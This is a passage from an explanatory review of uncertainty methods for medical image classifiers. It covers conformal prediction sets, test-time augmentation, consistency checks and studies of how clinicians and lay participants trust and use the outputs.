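Cullen and colleagues make other points that apply to both. They warn that the word "guaranteed" may persuade users that they need no other protection. They add that guarantees based on pixel distance are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts, and that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where to look for weaknesses. A hospital worried about fraud may get more from having the scanner digitally sign each image file, which would expose later changes of any size.

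The drawbacks mainly affect patients whose images nobody has attacked. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, RCP1 with a radius of 0.25 and $\sigma = 0.5$ covered the true class 96.6% of the time when the target was 90%, and its sets averaged 3.7 of the ten classes. The extra coverage comes from adding classes that an ordinary set would leave out. The noise at $\sigma = 0.5$ also moves the typical pixel by half the brightness range, which might hide a small nodule or a faint infiltrate. Gendler and colleagues found that networks without training on noisy images often gave large, uninformative sets, so a hospital could not simply add smoothing to a finished product. Some researchers first pass the noisy image through a second network that removes the noise, but that network could also remove a small sign of disease. The main experiments with these methods used everyday photographs, so how much diagnostic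 detail survives is unknown.

Ordinary variation between images isn't designed to cause errors, so a weaker guarantee may suit it better. Ghosh and colleagues proposed one in 2023, which Zargarbashi and Bojchevski contrast with their own. It requires the set to contain the true class at the chosen rate on average over the possible alterations, rather than under the worst one. For example, a patient who lies slightly crooked on the table produces a random tilt, which is better described by an average over likely tilts than by a search for the most damaging pattern of pixels.

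## Averaging and comparing predictions over altered copies of an image

*Test-time augmentation* (TTA) can reduce the effect of a random tilt by running the network on several altered copies of an image and averaging the predictions. Developers have long used it to make classifiers more accurate. Shanmugam and colleagues describe their work, presented at a computer vision conference in 2025, as the first to combine TTA with conformal prediction. Other researchers compare the predictions instead of averaging them, and treat disagreement as a warning that the result may be wrong.

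### From altered copies to a prediction set

TTA changes the class scores that go into a conformal method and leaves the rest of the method alone:

1. The program makes the altered copies, for instance by flipping, shifting or rotating the image.
2. It runs the network on the original and on each copy, and records the logits.
3. It multiplies the logits from each version by that version's weight, adds them up and applies softmax.
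4. It computes nonconformity scores from the combined class scores and compares them with a threshold, which the developer has fixed using combined scores too.

If $z_i^{(m)}$ is the logit of class $i$ on version $m$ and $\theta_m$ is the weight of that version, the combined logit is $\sum_m \theta_m z_i^{(m)}$. The example below uses the chest X-ray, its rotated copy and an invented mirror image, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3:

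| Class | Original | Rotated by 2° | Mirror image | Combined logit | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 2.85 | 2.91 | 2.70 | 2.82 | 0.51 |
| Infiltrate | 2.20 | 2.27 | 2.10 | 2.18 | 0.27 |
| Atelectasis | 1.39 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| Pneumonia | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| No finding | 0.00 | −0.41 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The rotation lowered the logit for atelectasis and the mirror image raised it, so the two changes largely cancel.

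Shanmugam and colleagues learn the weights from labelled images by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which developers also minimise in training. The weights need not add up to one. If all versions of an image gave identical logits, weights adding up to 0.8 would have the same effect as a temperature of 1.25, so learning the weights can also recalibrate the scores.

The researchers used 20% of the held-out images to fit the weights and the other 80% to set the threshold. Using the same images for both could break the coverage guarantee. In an extreme case, a very flexible rule might give the true class a score of at least 0.95 on every calibration image. The threshold would then exclude any class scoring below 0.95, and the prediction sets for new patients would often miss the true class. A dozen weights can't fit the images this closely, but any fitting makes the calibration images look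 easier than new ones. With separate images, the weights are already fixed when the developer sets the threshold, so calibration and new images go through the same procedure and remain exchangeable.

*Effect of Data Augmentation on Conformal Prediction for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) warns that data augmentation can make training, calibration and test data no longer exchangeable, which voids the coverage guarantee. In split conformal prediction, this risk arises when calibration images and new images are treated differently. A hospital would lose the guarantee if it averaged predictions over altered copies of each new X-ray but set its threshold using scores from unaveraged predictions.

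Splitting the labelled images does little harm when there are many. Shanmugam and colleagues had 25,000 held-out ImageNet images, which left 20,000 for the threshold, and TTA still reduced set sizes when they used only 10% for the weights. With the same 80/20 split, a hospital with 120 labelled X-rays and a 99% coverage target would have 96 left for the threshold. The method needs at least 99, so every set would contain every class.

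### How much smaller the sets become

Shanmugam and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 100,000 photographs of 10,000 species from iNaturalist, and 5,794 photographs of 200 kinds of bird from CUB-Birds. They used a 50-layer ResNet throughout, and ResNets with 101 and 152 layers on ImageNet. For each dataset, they divided the images at random into held-out and test halves, and repeated this ten times. With RAPS scores, 12 alterations and learned weights, the average set sizes changed as follows:

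| Coverage target | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CUB-Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37.8 → 31.2 | 61.4 → 53.2 | 15.3 → 14.0 |
| 95% | 5.6 → 4.9 | 8.0 → 6.7 | 3.6 → 3.6 |
| 90% | 2.5 → 2.3 | 2.9 → 2.6 | 2.0 → 1.9 |

Coverage stayed at or above the target in all nine cases. At the 99% target, the larger networks' sets shrank more than the 50-layer network's. The average ImageNet set went from 33.6 to 25.7 classes for the 101-layer ResNet and from 29.6 to 23.6 for the 152-layer one. At the 95% and 90% targets, the larger networks' sets shrank by a slightly smaller percentage than the 50-layer network's. At all three targets, the 101-layer network with TTA gave smaller sets than the 152-layer network without it, but the 101-layer network had to run once for every copy of the image.

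Two alterations, a flip and a slight crop, produced most of the gain on ImageNet. With equal weights, they reduced the average set size at the 99% target to 31.7 classes, almost as low as with 12 alterations and learned weights. But on iNaturalist, with APS instead of RAPS, the same two alterations increased the average set size from 131.7 to 145.4 classes.

Results on CUB-Birds did not improve consistently. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest this is because the dataset has too few held-out images, about a tenth as many as ImageNet. Their explanation is supported by the fact that equal weights, which need no learning, gave smaller average sets than learned weights at all three targets (3.1 against 3.6 at 95%), though the differences were within the variation between splits. Two other results count against it. TTA could reduce set sizes on ImageNet with only 1,250 held-out images, and its advantage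 on CUB-Birds faded as the number of held-out images grew. The explanation therefore remains unsettled, which matters for hospitals because their labelled collections are often closer in size to CUB-Birds than to ImageNet.

Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2021) found in *Better Aggregation for Test-Time Augmentation* that averaging over copies with equal weights can turn many correct predictions into wrong ones, even when overall accuracy rises. Learned weights can exclude unhelpful copies. In the 2025 experiments, blurring, reduced sharpness and shearing consistently received a weight of zero, so software could skip three model runs per image. A hospital would need to choose its own list of alterations, because one of the 12 reduces the image to 16 brightness levels per colour channel, which might erase a faint infiltrate.

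The method also made prediction sets smaller on ImageNet photographs with four kinds of corruption, using weights and thresholds from undamaged images. Coverage fell below the target with and without TTA, which can happen because conformal prediction does not guarantee coverage under distribution shift. TTA did not lower coverage further, and it raised coverage at the 95% target for photographs with altered contrast.

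Smaller sets may be less reliable signs of an easy image. Shanmugam and colleagues grouped the ImageNet test images by set size and recorded the largest gap between a group's coverage and the target. At the 90% target, TTA increased this gap from 13 to 32 percentage points. Coverage can't exceed 90% by more than 10 points, so a gap of 32 points means one group's sets contained the true class only about 58% of the time. The researchers report that the change was not statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with the gap's standard deviation over the ten splits of only 7 points without TTA and 10 with it. However, the group with low coverage may contain few images, and at the 99% target the gap stayed at about one point.

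### Ten per cent or thirty

MIT's announcement gives a reduction in set size of "up to 30 percent", while the paper's abstract gives 10 to 14% on average. The 10% is for undamaged images, for which the nine reductions in the table above average 11%. The 14% is for the corrupted photographs.

The 30% figure could come from either of two results. In an earlier draft, Shanmugam and colleagues applied it to the classes with the largest prediction sets, not to the average over all images. In the published paper, the average APS set on ImageNet also shrank by 30% at the 99% target, from 98.5 classes to 69.0. The corresponding reduction on iNaturalist was 35%.

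Even with altered copies, APS gives a set of 69.0 classes, far larger than the 37.8 that RAPS gives without them. APS also missed the 99% coverage target, reaching 98.0% without altered copies and 98.5% with them, and these shortfalls are too large to be due to chance with 20,000 calibration images. A developer who already uses RAPS should expect the smaller figure.

### Why averaging shortens the lists

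TTA mostly makes the prediction sets smaller without changing the top class. Only 3% of the sets that shrank belonged to images whose top class TTA had corrected, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 76.1% to 77.1%. TTA mainly raised the true class in the ranking on difficult images, where it might move from 200th place to 100th.

Averaging can shrink the prediction sets for all images by improving the ranks of the true classes on hard ones. Suppose a simplified method lists the same number of top-ranked classes for every image, and the list must include the true class for 990 of 1,000 held-out images to reach 99% coverage. If the 990th smallest rank of the true class is 40, every list has 40 classes. If averaging improves the ranks on the hard images enough to lower that number to 33, every list shrinks to 33 classes, including those for easy images whose scores have not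 changed.

Shanmugam and colleagues measured this list length directly. TTA shortened the list on ImageNet and iNaturalist but not on the bird dataset, the same pattern as the set sizes. A hospital could make the same comparison on its existing calibration images before committing to the extra model runs.

TTA also lowers the top score on average, but this alone would probably enlarge APS sets, as temperature scaling did in Dabah and Tirer's experiments. The sets more likely shrink because averaging smooths the tiny, noisy scores that inflate them. RAPS already penalises low-ranked classes, which would explain why it gains less from TTA.

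The lists shrank most for classes that started with the longest ones. A chest X-ray program with five findings has little to gain from this, because the true class can rise at most four places in the ranking. Even with 1,000 classes, the average reduction at a 90% target was only about a quarter of a class. MIT's announcement opens with chest X-rays, but the experiments give no estimate of the benefit for a short list of diagnoses.

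### Whether the sets become more stable

Shanmugam and colleagues begin by suggesting that test-time augmentation (TTA) could make prediction sets both smaller and more stable. Their experiments measure set size, coverage and how coverage varies with set size. They do not compare the set for an image with the set for an altered version of it, in either the main text or the supplement, so the paper does not show whether TTA would reduce the share of sets that changed size after a flip, which was 75%.

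In a thesis, one of the paper's co-authors does claim an improvement. *Data Augmentation and Conformal Prediction* (Lu, 2023) combined TTA with conformal prediction in five ways, using ImageNet and the skin photographs of Fitzpatrick 17k. According to the abstract, some methods improved the size and stability of the sets, and the best choices depended on the dataset. The abstract does not define stability, which could mean agreement between the sets for altered versions of an image or consistent results over different calibration sets. No later study appears to have tested agreement between the sets directly.

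If a program averages its predictions for an image and its mirror image with equal weights, it gets the same average whichever one the clinician submits. The prediction set is then also the same, provided the score has no random part. With unequal weights, some difference remains. Suppose atelectasis has a logit of 1.39 on an X-ray and 1.19 on its mirror image, and the submitted version gets a weight of 0.7. The combined logit is then 1.33 if the clinician submits the original and 1.25 if the clinician submits the mirror image. Averaging reduces the difference from 0.20 to 0.08, but that could still move atelectasis across the threshold.

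Rotation is harder to average out with the published list of alterations because the list includes only one rotated copy, at a random angle of up to 10 degrees in either direction. That angle can change each time the program runs, so the same X-ray can receive different prediction sets. Averaging over many fixed angles within this range should give steadier results. For an X-ray tilted by two degrees, the averaged angles would overlap by 90% with those for an upright one. This method resembles randomised smoothing, with rotations in place of pixel noise, but it has no worst-case guarantee.

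### Disagreement as a warning

Averaging discards the disagreement between copies, although a prediction that changes after slight blurring seems less trustworthy than one that does not. Kalita and Singh tested this idea with their six mild alterations. For each image, they calculated the share $S$ of altered copies that kept the original top class, and the average change $D$ in the top score. They combined the two into a *consistency score*:

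$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

Suppose effusion remains the top class in five of six copies of the chest X-ray, and the top score changes by an average of 0.03. Then $S$ is 0.83, $D$ is 0.03 and the consistency score is 0.90.

Over 201 evaluations, this score detected errors on unaltered images less well than the top class score alone. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions:

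| Networks | Evaluations | Top class score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks, only the final layer trained | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Three vision transformers, only the final layer trained | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| 14 networks fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| 13 networks of varied design | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles that differ only in the final layer | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 |

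In the first row, the deficit was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). It was larger on the retinal scans, where the consistency score reached 0.693 and the top score 0.778. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute, because the network has to process each image seven times.

The share of agreeing copies did not help detect the network's confident errors, where a warning would be most useful. Among predictions with a top score of at least 0.90, it separated right from wrong no better than chance (AUROC 0.508).

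The logit margin explains most of this result. The margin largely determines which images change their top class, and the program can compute it without altered copies. Agreement between copies adds information only if correct and incorrect predictions with the same margin respond differently to the alterations. Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and found almost no such difference. Within a group, the size of the logit change predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515.

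Averaging did better than counting agreements. For the 14 fully trained networks, the top score after averaging predictions over flipped and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the ordinary top score. For the 13 varied networks, averaging only matched the ordinary score. A hospital that can run the model several times per image would therefore do better to average the predictions than to count how many agree.

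### Noise and deliberate attacks

The consistency score was more useful when something had made the network confidently wrong. On CIFAR-10 photographs with four kinds of added noise, average confidence was 38 points higher than accuracy, and the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin's. Blurring was the most informative alteration. A score computed from the blurred copy alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the prediction then changes, the noise probably caused the original prediction.

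Over all 19 kinds of corruption, however, the consistency score was slightly worse than the top score (0.828 against 0.835). Kalita and Singh also trained a detector that used both kinds of information. It improved error detection under noise by 0.067 when trained on examples that included other kinds of noise, but by only 0.002 when trained on blur, weather and similar effects. A hospital would therefore need labelled examples of a very similar fault in its own scanner.

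Kalita and Singh also tested deliberate attacks, which changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range to push the network towards a wrong class. The consistency score distinguished attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the top score. A value below 0.5 means that attacked images usually had higher top scores than clean ones, so a high top score was a sign of this attack. When the researchers allowed changes of up to 8/255, the top score's AUROC fell to 0.023. Treating high top scores as suspicious would then have given an AUROC of 0.977, well above the consistency score's 0.726.

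An attacker who knows about the check can evade it by searching for changes that keep the wrong prediction stable under the six alterations. With the strongest version of this attack at 4/255, detection fell to an AUROC of 0.09, but only 6% of these attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% of ordinary ones. Kalita and Singh tried only one attack of this type and do not claim that the check makes a network secure. All the noise and attack experiments used small everyday photographs.

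### A certificate without labels

The logit margin can partly replace the altered copies. Kalita and Singh's *no-flip certificate*, described earlier, uses a threshold on the margin to identify images whose top class should stay the same under the six alterations. Suppose a hospital runs the network on 99 past X-rays, which need no labels, and on their altered copies. For each X-ray, it computes $\sqrt{2}$ times the longest logit change. At an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these values. If the threshold is 2.4, the example X-ray fails because its margin is only 0.65, while an X-ray with a margin of 3 passes.

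In the experiments, the networks correctly classified 98.9% of the certified images and 82.6% of the others, so the certificate also works as a filter for reliable answers. But the certificate is a cut-off on the logit margin, and any confidence measure that ranks errors well would filter images in a similar way.

How many images pass depends on the network and the data. At an error rate of 5%, 63.5% of STL-10's images of everyday objects passed with vision transformers, a much larger share than for CIFAR-10 photographs with convolutional networks. When the researchers corrupted the CIFAR-10 photographs but kept the threshold from clean ones, less than 1% passed. None of the predictions for those images flipped, although the guarantee no longer applied.

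### Stable but wrong

A network's predictions can agree across altered copies of an image and still be wrong, and the retinal scans show this most clearly. The scans belong to four classes: new blood vessels under the retina, swelling caused by diabetes, drusen (small deposits linked to age-related macular degeneration) and normal. The four convolutional networks classified only 62 to 65% of the scans correctly, yet they kept their top class on 91 to 93% of the altered copies. Rotation, one of the six alterations, had no effect on these tiny images, but the share is still 90 to 92% without it.

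Part of the cause was that 47% of the training scans were normal and 8% showed drusen, whereas the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. A ResNet-18 with only its final layer trained recognised just 12% of the drusen scans. Its wrong predictions on those scans were as stable as its other predictions.

Kalita and Singh corrected for this by adding $\ln(\pi_{\text{test}}/\pi_{\text{train}})$ to each logit, where $\pi$ is the share of scans in a class. This prevalence correction follows from Bayes' rule. It adds $\ln(0.25/0.08)$, or 1.14, to the logit for drusen and subtracts 0.64 from the logit for normal scans. Across all the convolutional networks and training methods they tried on the scans, the share of drusen recognised rose from 14% to 53%. The gap between average consistency and accuracy fell by about 40%, from 0.264 to 0.162.

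They then reproduced the failure in everyday photographs. They removed 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 training images, after which the network recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in a balanced test set. Its predictions for these test pictures still stayed the same under 82% of the alterations. Correcting for prevalence removed most of the increase in the gap.

The remaining gap on the retinal scans has no full explanation. A ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans also had a large gap, of 0.206, which is evidence against the explanation that networks trained on everyday photographs use the wrong features for retinas.

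In a clinic with the same mix of patients as the training data, overall accuracy would look better because drusen would be rare. The network would still miss most drusen scans, and neither of the remedies based on altered copies would reveal these errors. If the network predicts "normal" for every copy, the average prediction is also "normal" and there is no disagreement to detect. A prediction set might still include drusen as a second possibility if its score cleared the threshold.

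## What unreliable scores and unstable sets mean for clinicians' trust

A clinician relies on a classifier well by following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Trust, meaning how dependable the clinician believes the classifier to be, can rise without any improvement in decisions. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, gave 30 people recruited online 18 small everyday photographs to label. Half of them saw the network's top class, and the other half saw a RAPS prediction set with a coverage target of 90%. Those who saw sets rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the others. Both groups labelled 76% of the photographs correctly, even though the researchers had chosen the photographs so that on a third of them the top class was wrong and the set contained the right one. With only 15 people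 per group, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, warn that clinicians may follow wrong recommendations or dismiss right ones because their trust does not match the system's reliability on each case. The first mistake is more likely when a score is too high, and the second when it is too low.

### From a probability to a treatment

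A doctor can use a calibrated probability to choose between two actions by comparing their expected harms. Let $p$ be the probability of disease, $a$ the harm of treating a patient who does not have it, and $b$ the harm of not treating a patient who does. Treating has an expected harm of $(1-p)a$, and not treating has an expected harm of $pb$. Treatment is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

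The earlier threshold of 0.048 for a pneumonia test comes from this formula, with $a = 1$ and $b = 20$.

Suppose a program reports an effusion, and the doctor can either drain the fluid at once or confirm it first with an ultrasound scan. In this invented example, waiting for the scan costs a patient with an effusion 1 unit of harm, and putting a needle into the chest of a patient without one costs 19 units. The threshold for draining at once is 19/20, or 0.95. The program displays 0.97, so the doctor drains. But if the network is as overconfident as the one in the earlier ECE example, only 90% of patients with this score have an effusion. The total harm for 100 such patients would be:

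| Action | If 97 have an effusion | If 90 have an effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Drain at once | 57 | 190 |
| Scan first | 97 | 90 |

The misstated score reverses the decision and more than doubles the harm. An error of the same size elsewhere on the scale might have no effect. If the program displayed 0.80 and the true frequency were 0.73, the doctor would scan first either way.

Averaged over all patients, the extra harm from such errors cannot exceed $a+b$ times the ECE. This is because a misstated score reverses a decision only when the threshold lies between the score and the true frequency, so the extra harm per patient is at most $a+b$ times the error in the score. In the example, this limit is 20 × 0.07, or 1.4 units, and the actual extra harm is 1.0. Hullman and colleagues note that a limit of this kind holds for every decision with bounded stakes, but that it is loose. Calculating the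 limit also requires the ECE of the effusion score, whereas most papers report the ECE of the top class.

Even a perfectly calibrated score can be wrong for a doctor who has information the network lacks. Suppose 80% of patients with a score of 0.80 have an effusion. The doctor then learns something about one of these patients that is eight times as common in patients without an effusion as in those with one. If this information is independent of the image given the diagnosis, the odds of an effusion fall from 4 to 0.5, and the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.33.

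Hullman and colleagues point out that the usual argument for trusting calibrated probabilities assumes that the clinician has no information beyond what the model used. They add that when people and statistical models work from the same information, people have tended to do worse on average. A clinician therefore has the strongest reason to overrule a calibrated score when they know something the network has not used, such as last week's scan or the patient's history.

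### Choosing from a set

Clinicians cannot apply the formula to a prediction set because the set contains no probabilities. The set for the opening example lists effusion, infiltrate and atelectasis, whose class scores were 0.52, 0.27 and 0.12. An X-ray with scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.31 would get the same set, even though effusion is much less certain. Hullman and colleagues argue that no single way of using a set is best for someone who wants to minimise average harm, and that researchers have largely failed to acknowledge this.

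People still find uses for prediction sets. In experiments, some participants form their own answer and check whether the set contains it, while others consider only the listed classes. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

Hullman and colleagues discuss a result by Kiyani and colleagues on how to use prediction sets when a cautious decision maker knows only their coverage and wants to limit the harm in all but a small share of cases. For error rates up to one half, the best rule is to find each action's worst outcome over the classes in the set and take the action whose worst outcome is mildest. If the set contains effusion and infiltrate, the worst outcome is 19 units for draining and 1 for scanning, so the doctor scans. If it contains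 only effusion, the doctor drains.

This rule accounts only for diagnoses in the set. In the opening example, pneumonia scored 0.06, above the 0.048 threshold for a follow-up test, but the 90% set leaves it out, so a doctor following the rule would not consider it. The rule can also be too cautious. At a stricter coverage target, infiltrate might stay in the set with a true probability of 0.02. The doctor would then scan first, at a cost of 98 units per 100 patients, although draining would cost 38.

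A developer can instead design the sets around the harms. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) does this for severe errors in the actions that follow from a set, then tests whether the data support the claimed limit on the error rate. The data supported the overall claims for COVID-19 images and ISIC skin images at a limit of 5%, but supported no claim in any of the three imaging tasks at 1%, because there were too few severe cases. To conclude with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, a hospital needs 299 independent severe cases without an error, compared with 59 for a limit of 5%. Testing several claims at once requires more cases.

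### What people do with sets

Prediction sets can help people more than fixed-length lists. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested 450 people recruited online on three tasks that needed no specialist knowledge: naming an object shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's top three classes, and 50 saw a RAPS set with about the same coverage as the three-class list. People with sets were more accurate than people with lists on all three tasks. The difference was 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, a medium effect.

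On the emotion task, people given sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those given lists, but the model's top class was right 67.2% of the time. The sets contained the correct emotion for about 92% of the comments, so in at least 32% of all answers people chose wrongly although the right answer was in the set. This supports the objection of Hullman and colleagues, since the main difficulty was choosing within the set. Cresswell and colleagues did not show participants the class scores or the order of the classes, so their experiment does not establish that sets are better than calibrated probabilities.

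The participants chose an answer from the set about as often as its stated coverage. On the emotion task, for example, they did so 92% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean they relied on the set sensibly, because the totals can match even if people overrule it on the wrong cases. The participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, which gave them a chance to learn how far to trust the model, whereas a clinician may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never find out whether the program was right. On objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, its help tended to make people less accurate than they were alone.

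Probabilities and sets met in a larger experiment. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 American adults recruited online to label 16 photographs each, choosing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers had corrupted 12 of the 16 with effects such as heavy blur or snow. One group worked alone, one saw the top class with its score, one saw the ten top classes with their scores, and one saw a RAPS set with a 95% target. The sets listed the classes in order of confidence but without scores. The percentages of correct labels included:

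| Photographs | No help | Top class | Ten classes | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41 | 63 | 64 | 66 |
| Corrupted and hard, sets averaging 30 classes | 24 | 17 | 36 | 45 |
| Corrupted and hard, sets averaging 91 classes | 52 | 41 | 30 | 51 |

The best display depended on the image. On corrupted photographs that were still easy for the network, people shown prediction sets scored 80%, the lowest of any group that had help, while those shown only the top class scored 90%. Sets had their clearest advantage in the second row, where the top class was always wrong. In the third row, people with sets did no better than people with no help.

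That advantage may not carry over to a hospital with a new scanner. The sets contained the true class for 90% of the hard corrupted images that Zhang and colleagues selected. Coverage under these corruptions was typically about 80%, and it can fall much further under other kinds of distribution shift. The researchers say it is unclear whether large sets would still help if coverage fell.

People were less accurate when prediction sets were longer. On hard, uncorrupted photographs, people shown sets were right 74% of the time when the sets averaged 8 classes and 53% when they averaged about 51. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long lists take more mental effort, but the photographs with long lists were also harder, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Cresswell and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of length in the emotion task, where they kept the same model and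 raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 classes. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the extra classes in a prediction set may not reflect real medical doubt. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical screening images with the diagnoses several experts gave for each image. Three conformal methods reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. A clinician who reads a long set as a list of serious possibilities could therefore order tests that no expert would have suggested.

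### Reading 95% as one patient's probability

Even specialists sometimes misstate what coverage means. In their introductory example, Bellotti and Zhao write that a prediction set containing diseases B and D at a 95% confidence level means the patient has B or D with 95% probability. Hullman and colleagues find similar statements in applied papers that call the guarantee "personalized" or "individualized", and Bhattacharyya and colleagues make the same mistake in their work on skin lesions. Researchers make a comparable error with confidence intervals.

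The 95% coverage rate is an average over patients, so the set for any one patient may be more or less likely than that to contain the true diagnosis. A doctor who assumes that every set has a 95% chance of containing it may rely too much on the sets for hard images.

The misreading can also lead a doctor to give up a correct diagnosis. Hullman and colleagues give an example with three unnamed states. In a medical version, a doctor might initially give effusion a probability of 50%, infiltrate 33% and atelectasis 17%. The program then shows a 95% set containing only infiltrate and atelectasis. If the doctor divides 95% between these two in proportion to their earlier probabilities, infiltrate rises to 63%, atelectasis rises to 32%, and effusion drops to 5%. This would be justified only if sets of exactly this kind contained the true diagnosis 95% of the time, which the guarantee does not ensure.

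The coverage guarantee holds for any number of calibration images, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few. For a 95% target, 19 images are enough in theory. But the guarantee is an average over all hospitals. About one in seven hospitals that calibrated on 19 images would have true coverage below 90%, compared with almost none that calibrated on 999.

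How often clinicians misread coverage is unknown. Zhang and colleagues list it as an open question, and Cresswell and colleagues told participants the coverage but did not test how they understood it. A display could reduce the ambiguity by giving coverage as a count, such as "the list contained the final diagnosis for 90 of the last 100 patients." It could also give the count for patients whose lists were as long as the current patient's, which would show whether long lists are less reliable than short ones.

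### Confident wrong advice

People often follow a prediction set even when every class in it is wrong. In a second experiment by Babbar and colleagues, 60 people labelled 15 photographs, three of which had ordinary RAPS sets containing only wrong classes. People who saw those sets chose a class from them 93% of the time. The other group saw no sets for these three photographs and did better on them. Some people would have made the same mistakes without a set because the photographs were hard, but the researchers warn against showing people large sets with misleading classes.

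The same thing happened with lists in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. For the photographs in the last row of the table, the list of ten classes contained the right one only 20% of the time. People who saw the list were right 30% of the time, compared with 52% for people who worked alone, so wrong advice had evidently replaced some correct judgments.

A warning about the system's average performance may not prevent this. Gurney and colleagues draw on a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI system's performance. Telling participants the system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them how well it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the system was confident and wrong. They did not report understanding the system any better. The paper's abstract does not specify whether the participants were clinicians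 or how large the improvement was, so the result is more an idea to test in medical software than a basis for designing it.

A plausible reason for the difference is that an overall accuracy of 90% is the same for every patient, so it doesn't help clinicians decide which results to overrule. A chest X-ray program could instead find the 50 labelled past X-rays most like the new one and report that the network was right on 31 of them (62%). That figure would be rough, with a standard error of about seven percentage points, but it would still distinguish this patient from one whose similar cases the network nearly always got right.

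### Studies with clinicians

Fewer studies have tested doctors than members of the public, and most of those do not measure how conformal sets affect diagnosis from images. The closest is *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), which tested prediction sets with cardiologists reading electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The sets improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.53 standard deviations on complex cases and by 0.67 for cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. Written explanations suited to the case improved accuracy further. These effects are about as large as those Cresswell and colleagues found with the public, but they cannot be converted directly into percentage points.

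*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on confident errors with 72 physicians trained in the use of AI. The physicians received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. To counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough checking, the researchers showed one group the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, based on the average of three language models. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the physicians who saw only the recommendations.

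The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it cannot show which one helped. The rating for each case is the more likely cause, because overall accuracy made no difference in the study that Gurney and colleagues describe. However, neither study used a classifier's class scores. A traffic light based on badly calibrated scores could show green for the confident errors it is meant to catch.

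Radiologists have tried a similar warning on mammograms. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a study by Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do from that year's conference of the Radiological Society of North America. Their program sorts its own results into three zones. In the "rule-in" zone its positive result is reliable, in the "rule-out" zone its negative result is reliable, and in the uncertain zone radiologists should rely on their own assessment. The results were:

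| | Sensitivity | Negative results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reading | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with three zones | 95.0% | 94.6% |

The gain in sensitivity is large, although the article's summary gives the last figure as 93%. Specificity and overall ability to separate cancers from healthy cases did not differ significantly, which suggests a small study given how much sensitivity rose. Bahl says larger studies are needed. The mix of test images also cannot have resembled ordinary screening. If radiologists detect 61.7% of cancers and only 66.4% of their negative results are correct, roughly half the images must show cancer. In real screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, more than 99% of negative results would be correct under any of the three methods.

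None of these trials compares calibrated with uncalibrated percentages. The University of California, San Francisco has registered a trial that comes closer. Clinicians will assess patients with chest pain or shortness of breath using AI probabilities, with or without 95% confidence intervals. Some predictions will be deliberately misleading, to test whether the intervals help clinicians recover from bad advice.

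### Two answers for the same X-ray

A clinician who sees a diagnosis disappear after a slight rotation of the image would probably trust the program less, but this is an inference. None of the experiments described here showed participants an AI system's answers to two nearly identical images, so they cannot show whether clinicians would notice the change or what they would conclude from it.

In ordinary use, a clinician submits each X-ray once and sees one prediction set, so instability goes unnoticed and cannot reduce trust. The greater risk is that the clinician takes the absence of atelectasis from the set as firm evidence against it, although a two-degree tilt would have put it back. Someone might notice the change only when a technician repeats the X-ray or another hospital runs a compressed copy.

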